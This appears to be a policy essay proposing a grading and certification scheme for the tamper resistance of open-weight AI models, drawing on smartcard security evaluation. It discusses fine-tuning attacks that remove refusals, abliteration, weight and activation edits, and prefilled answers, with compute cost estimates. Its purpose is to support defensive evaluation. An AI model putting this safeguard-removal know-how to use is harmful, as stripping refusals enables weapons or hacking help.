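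Thinking Machines evaluated the model internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. FAR.AI, one of the four, tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and that the fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking.

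This is the weaker, comparative kind of claim, and an outsider can do little to check it because the company's assessment includes no scores or budgets and does not name the comparison models. The company describes training Inkling to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects themselves. The template would list the budget, the harm threshold and the expiry date as "missing".

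Thinking Machines states clearly that nobody can treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, so it makes no claim of tamper resistance.

Inkling's size would not provide much resistance either. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, six times as many as for the Deep Ignorance models. At the same GPU efficiency, that would take 60 GPU-hours and cost about $275. The weights alone would fill at least 14 H200s at 16 bits per parameter, so an attacker would need a more complicated set-up. The real cost would therefore be higher, but probably still far below the cost of training such a model.

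Thinking Machines hopes eventually to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It hypothesizes that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out. If so, developers could leave those documents out of the training data. The company presents this as an open question and concedes that a capable model might re-derive what the filter removed.

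The evidence on data filtering so far is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting the proteins of a particular family of viruses only when trained on data from that family. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model's internal signals still predicted the virulence of influenza strains, 77 percent better than those of a general Llama model. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so this doesn't show how much capability the filter removed.

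gpt-oss seems at first to count against the hypothesis as well. OpenAI reduced several of its biology datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. But a model that has seen half the documents on a subject may have learned most of the facts in them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, and that difference may explain why their filter worked. The hypothesis is also harder to apply to hacking, since the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it.

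### What a higher grade would take

An outside team could test the Deep Ignorance models for grade 2 cheaply, once someone had set a harm threshold and a utility floor. Forty attempts at 100 GPU-hours each would cost about $18,400 at JarvisLabs' on-demand price, less than 4 percent of the $476,000 computing contract under which O'Brien and colleagues trained the models. The claim would need the words "for fine-tuning only" unless the models also withstood weight edits, activation edits and prefilled answers.

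Grade 3 makes little sense for a model this small, because the 10,000 GPU-hours it allows are nearly two-thirds of the compute used to train the model. A developer who wanted that grade would have to filter the data for a much larger model, perhaps add suppression during training, and let the attackers produce new specialist documents.

More refusal training is unlikely to improve gpt-oss's resistance grade. A good grade would require training a version on far more thoroughly filtered data, then attacking it by reintroducing the removed documents. OpenAI could more easily strengthen its existing capability claim by testing the exact released file, publishing how much compute its attacks used, and having an outside team repeat the attacks with current tools.

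Thinking Machines would need to publish its scores and comparison models before anyone could judge its claim. It would then need to train Inkling for dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. To earn a resistance grade, it would also have to build a model that uses its idea about separating abilities, and release that model for others to attack.

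## Who should evaluate a claim and when a grade should lapse

A grade for an open-weight model depends on who tested it, and it can go out of date within months. Anyone who sets up a grading scheme has to choose the testers, decide how much of their work to publish, and set a rule for when a grade lapses. Smartcard certifiers have dealt with these questions for decades and have still missed serious flaws in chips with the highest ratings.

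### Four possible testers

| Tester | Independence | Who pays | Access before release | Hazardous tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | The developer | Complete | Depends on the company |
| A laboratory the developer hires | Partial | The developer | Set by contract | Needs specialist staff and secure premises |
| A public institute | High, unless the government wants the release | Taxpayers | Usually voluntary | Best placed |
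| An open challenge with prizes | High | A prize fund | Little or none | Unsafe with real hazardous material |

The developer has to test first, because only the developer can change the model before its weights are released. But developers have tended to report higher figures for tamper resistance than outsiders have, so a grading scheme also needs outside testing.

A smartcard evaluation is paid for by a sponsor, who may be the developer, the card issuer or another customer, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024). The sponsor also picks the laboratory and negotiates the price and timetable, so a laboratory with a reputation for harshness could lose business. The certification body is a check on this pressure, and in France it doesn't charge the developer, according to Lomne's *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (2016). A scheme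 for models could go further by having the developer pay the scheme, which would then choose the laboratory.

A public institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can more easily justify holding dangerous biological data. But it may have too few staff to test every model, and its government may want national developers to succeed. Özcan and colleagues cite a White House adviser's 2025 statement as a sign of growing support for making the United States a leader in open-weight AI.

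Open challenges can find flaws that laboratories miss, as outsiders have done with certified chips. However, a developer can't run one before release without giving contestants the weights, and a challenge run after release comes too late to affect the release decision. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of tamper resistance, because the prize may not cover the work needed. If a skilled engineer costs $15,000 a month, a $10,000 prize pays for less than three weeks of work.

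Contestants who break a real biology safeguard would end up with a dangerous model. They could instead attack a harmless stand-in, such as a model the developer has protected against learning about invented authors, as in the main test of gradient sealing. A quick success would show that the method is weak, but failure would show much less, because real attackers may have better data on viruses than contestants have on the invented authors.

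The most sensible arrangement is probably for a laboratory chosen by the scheme to run most of the tests before release, a public institute to run the hazardous ones, and prizes after release to help reveal when a grade should lapse.

### How much work a test takes

ENISA suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, but this can fall to one for a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body.

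The illustrative scale for models would often need more. The table uses each grade's full budget and assumes $15,000 per person-month and $4.59 per GPU-hour:

| Test | Work | Labour | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip at AVA_VAN.5 | 3 person-months | $45,000 | not comparable |
| One grade 2 attempt | 1 person-week | $3,500 | $459 |
| Forty grade 2 attempts | 40 person-weeks | $138,000 | $18,360 |
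| One grade 3 attempt | 15 person-months | $225,000 | $45,900 |

Labour costs far more than computing in every row for a model. Testers can reuse their code, so forty attempts would probably take less than forty weeks, but reusing code would also make the attempts less independent of each other.

With three person-months, a laboratory could make about 13 full grade 2 attempts. Even if it drew them at random and all 13 failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 21 percent. The smartcard benchmark is a reasonable minimum for grade 2 but too small for grade 3.

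### The shared list of attacks

Two laboratories with the same budget can reach different results if they try different attacks. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* lists comparable results among the aims of the industry group behind the smartcard points table. Eurosmart lists a director from STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker with a commercial interest in the ratings.

Each laboratory starts with a list of possible attacks, drawn from its own experience and research and from the state of the art. The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance explains how evaluators then adapt the list to the product:

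- They remove an attack if the product's defences clearly block it.
- They add attacks that the design or source code suggests.
- They adjust the settings of the remaining attacks to suit the product.

If there is doubt about whether to include an attack, it stays on the list. Skipping a well-known attack requires a justification that the certification body accepts. The same rule would suit models, because it would prevent a developer from having abliteration dropped from a test just by saying that the defence stops it.

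The scoring also has to change. ENISA expects to revise its tables because computing power grows, new tools appear, and existing ones become cheaper and easier to get. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the web page for the scoring document, archives the older version, so readers can look up the rules behind an old score.

Software needs different methods, and GlobalPlatform (2026) has a working group on them. The group's tasks include rating software attacks, covering large amounts of code in limited time, and deciding what to do when a laboratory can't show that a weakness is exploitable. Model testers face this last problem whenever an attack almost reaches the harm threshold.

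Smartcard evaluators do not publish everything they know. According to the guidance, laboratories need a good knowledge of the state of the art, which is "not always published". A presentation on the Common Criteria website states that the group's worked examples use theoretical designs and publicly known countermeasures, partly to protect hardware developers. By contrast, PSA Certified (2025) published its catalogue of attack methods for connected devices.

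### Two flaws that evaluators missed

In 2017, researchers led by Matus Nemec announced ROCA, a flaw in how a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys. The library chose prime numbers with a recognisable structure, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones alone. Certified products had contained the flaw since at least 2012. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards and let holders renew them. Those certificates, which people use to sign documents and prove who they are, are separate from the chip's Common Criteria certificate.

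The second flaw, EUCLEAK, lasted much longer. Roche (2024) found it in Infineon's software for another kind of digital signature. One step of the calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values. An attacker who held a probe near the chip for a few minutes could record enough to recover the key with about a day of computing. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites.

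Roche did much of the work on a different card, which had a similar Infineon chip and on which he could load his own programs. ENISA tells evaluators to look for this kind of "sibling product".

The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the two highest vulnerability levels. Roche's slides count 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports, covering 18 chips. If each of 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is

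0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7 percent

So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance, or the evaluations were far from independent. Both are plausible. Roche believes nobody had previously shown such an attack on this version of the algorithm, so it was unlikely to be on anyone's list. A shared list makes results comparable, but it also leads every laboratory to miss the same attacks, so model testers should reserve part of their time for attacks that are not on it.

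heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that, after the discovery, Germany's certification body, BSI, issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips used in computers. Infineon had first updated the chips' software. BSI also said that the German identity card was not vulnerable, but it was still analyzing other products. Some products could be updated, but customers might have to manage the risk for others.

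BSI later issued new AVA_VAN.5 certificates for two of the chip families in Roche's list (BSI, 2025; BSI, 2026). The newly certified products may not have the flaw, because the software library can change while the chip keeps its name. Buyers need to check the library version as well as the chip.

### What to publish about a test on a model

Roche told Infineon and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, about EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024 and published it 137 days later. Yubico, which was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, released new firmware 17 days after the warning. Infineon had a working patch by late July. The delay before publication gave both companies time to fix their products.

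Delaying disclosure of an attack is less useful when the model is already public, because no patch can reach the copies people have downloaded. The delay may still give hosting sites and possible victims time to prepare. Before release, secrecy gives the developer time to retrain the model or cancel the release, which is another reason to do most of the testing at that stage.

Hiding a method that is already in public papers has little benefit. A laboratory can safely publish the model file's hash, the harm test, the thresholds, the classes of attack, the resources used, and the scores from both failed and successful attempts. It should withhold the tampered weights, any harmful training data, dangerous answers, and the exact settings of any new attack that works.

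But other people need those settings to check the result. A second laboratory could receive the full record under secure conditions and repeat the attack. The first laboratory could also publish a hash of the record on the day it announces the grade, so anyone who later sees the record can tell whether it has changed. Everyone else would still have to trust the two laboratories, which is a loss compared with ordinary science, but publishing a working recipe for a dangerous model would be worse.

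### Why grades for weights decay

New attack methods are the clearest reason a grade goes out of date. In 2026, Kuo and colleagues published two simple attacks that worked against both TAR, from 2024, and SEAM, from 2025. The protected weights have not changed, but anyone can now read how to attack them. Hardware attacks spread in the same way. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate the EUCLEAK attack, within months of its publication.

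The rise in GPU prices that SemiAnalysis reported made attacks more expensive in early 2026, at least for people who rent computers. But ENISA's expectation that computing power will grow is probably still right over several years, because newer chips do more work per hour. For the same reason, a grade in GPU-hours should name the chip.

Software is also reducing the skill an attacker needs. Automated tools like the one WYSU described in 2026 apply methods that people have already invented. AI agents that can also read a new paper, write the code and run the experiments make a limit such as "one skilled developer for a week" much less meaningful. A claim should specify whether the attacker may use such agents, and the testers should use the best ones available.

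### When a grade should lapse

Certificates under the EU scheme for IT products normally last up to five years, but evaluators review the underlying tests sooner. A chip's test results are commonly relied on for about 18 months before being reassessed. This fits Slegers' slides, which mark 1.5 years between the layers of a smartcard, such as the chip and the software on top of it.

The Example-7B claim lasts 12 months, or less if someone publishes an attack within the budget. Twelve months is probably the longest a grade for weights should last, given how quickly attack methods have changed. A public register could list each file's hash, its grade and the date the grade lapsed. A tampered copy has a different hash, so the original's grade would not apply to it.

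When a hardware certificate lapses, buyers can choose another product and owners can replace the old one. When a model's grade lapses, people who are about to download it can reconsider, but attackers who already have it can keep using their copies. The developer therefore needs to forecast, before release, what the grade will be throughout the period when the model could be useful to an attacker.

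Suppose the cheapest known successful attack costs C GPU-hours, the grade has a budget of B, and the cost of attacks halves every D months. The grade then lasts

D × log₂(C / B) months

If C is 400, B is 100 and D is six months, the grade lasts a year. For the grade to last three years, the attack needing the least compute at release would have to take 6,400 GPU-hours. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured D well enough to rely on it.

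Attacks can also improve in jumps. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that someone publishes an attack within the budget, the grade has a 51 percent chance of remaining valid for three years. To be 90 percent confident that it will last that long, the developer would need to bring the yearly chance below about 3.5 percent.

A developer who can't defend such a forecast should assume that attackers will eventually have the model without its safeguard. The developer should then ask whether that model would be too dangerous, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If it would, a safeguard that lasts a year justifies release only if people can prepare within that year.

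### What current rules ask

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 comes closest to this reasoning. Tse and colleagues call tests of dangerous ability under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and say that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states. They then sort releases into three zones:

- **Green**: full release, if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions
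- **Yellow**: staged or restricted release, with extra safeguards
- **Red**: no release until a new evaluation

The green zone doesn't depend on a durable safeguard. Durability matters in the yellow zone, where Tse and colleagues want estimates of the remaining risk to reflect how uncertain that durability is. They don't set an attack budget that a safeguard must withstand or a date when the result expires.

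Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The staged release gave the partners time to evaluate the model, but it did not make the model's refusals harder to remove, and a start-up launched a version without those refusals within the month.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For models with systemic risk, its safety chapter asks for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Özcan and colleagues add that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users, because misuse is so hard to monitor after release. Someone who modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties if the change significantly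 affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Those duties may matter to a company that sells tampered models, but they would hardly matter to an anonymous uploader.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specific to open-weight models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offered voluntary guidance. A March 2026 NIST report, which Tse and colleagues cite, covers the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after deployment, when a tamper-resistance test can no longer affect the release. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. None of these documents contains a scale for tamper resistance.

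### False comfort and small developers

Critics could say that a grade will make people trust safeguards too much. EUCLEAK supports this concern, since the affected chips had passed evaluations at the highest level. A minister who hears that a model is "grade 3" may not ask about excluded attacks or the expiry date. Tse and colleagues also warn that tests of safeguards can lead reviewers to overestimate how long the safeguards will last.

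However, the alternative to a grade is often a vague claim, which can reassure people just as much. A grade of 0 or 1, which most current refusal safeguards would probably get, should reassure nobody. This defence of grades holds only if people see a grade's limits along with it, so a scheme should forbid developers from advertising the number without the attacks it covers, the evidence label and the expiry date.

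Evaluation could also be too expensive for small developers. Forty grade 2 attempts could cost more than $150,000, which a large company could easily pay but a university group could not. If hosting sites or governments required a grade for every release, fewer small groups would publish models, and researchers would have fewer open models for studying safety.

A scheme can avoid most of this by grading only developers who claim tamper resistance. Thinking Machines makes no such claim for Inkling, so the model would need no grade. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the frontier, and the most intensive testing for those that exceed the best closed models. The obligation should depend on what the model can do, because a small company can also release a dangerous model. In that case, public money could fund the test, as it already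 funds certification in France.
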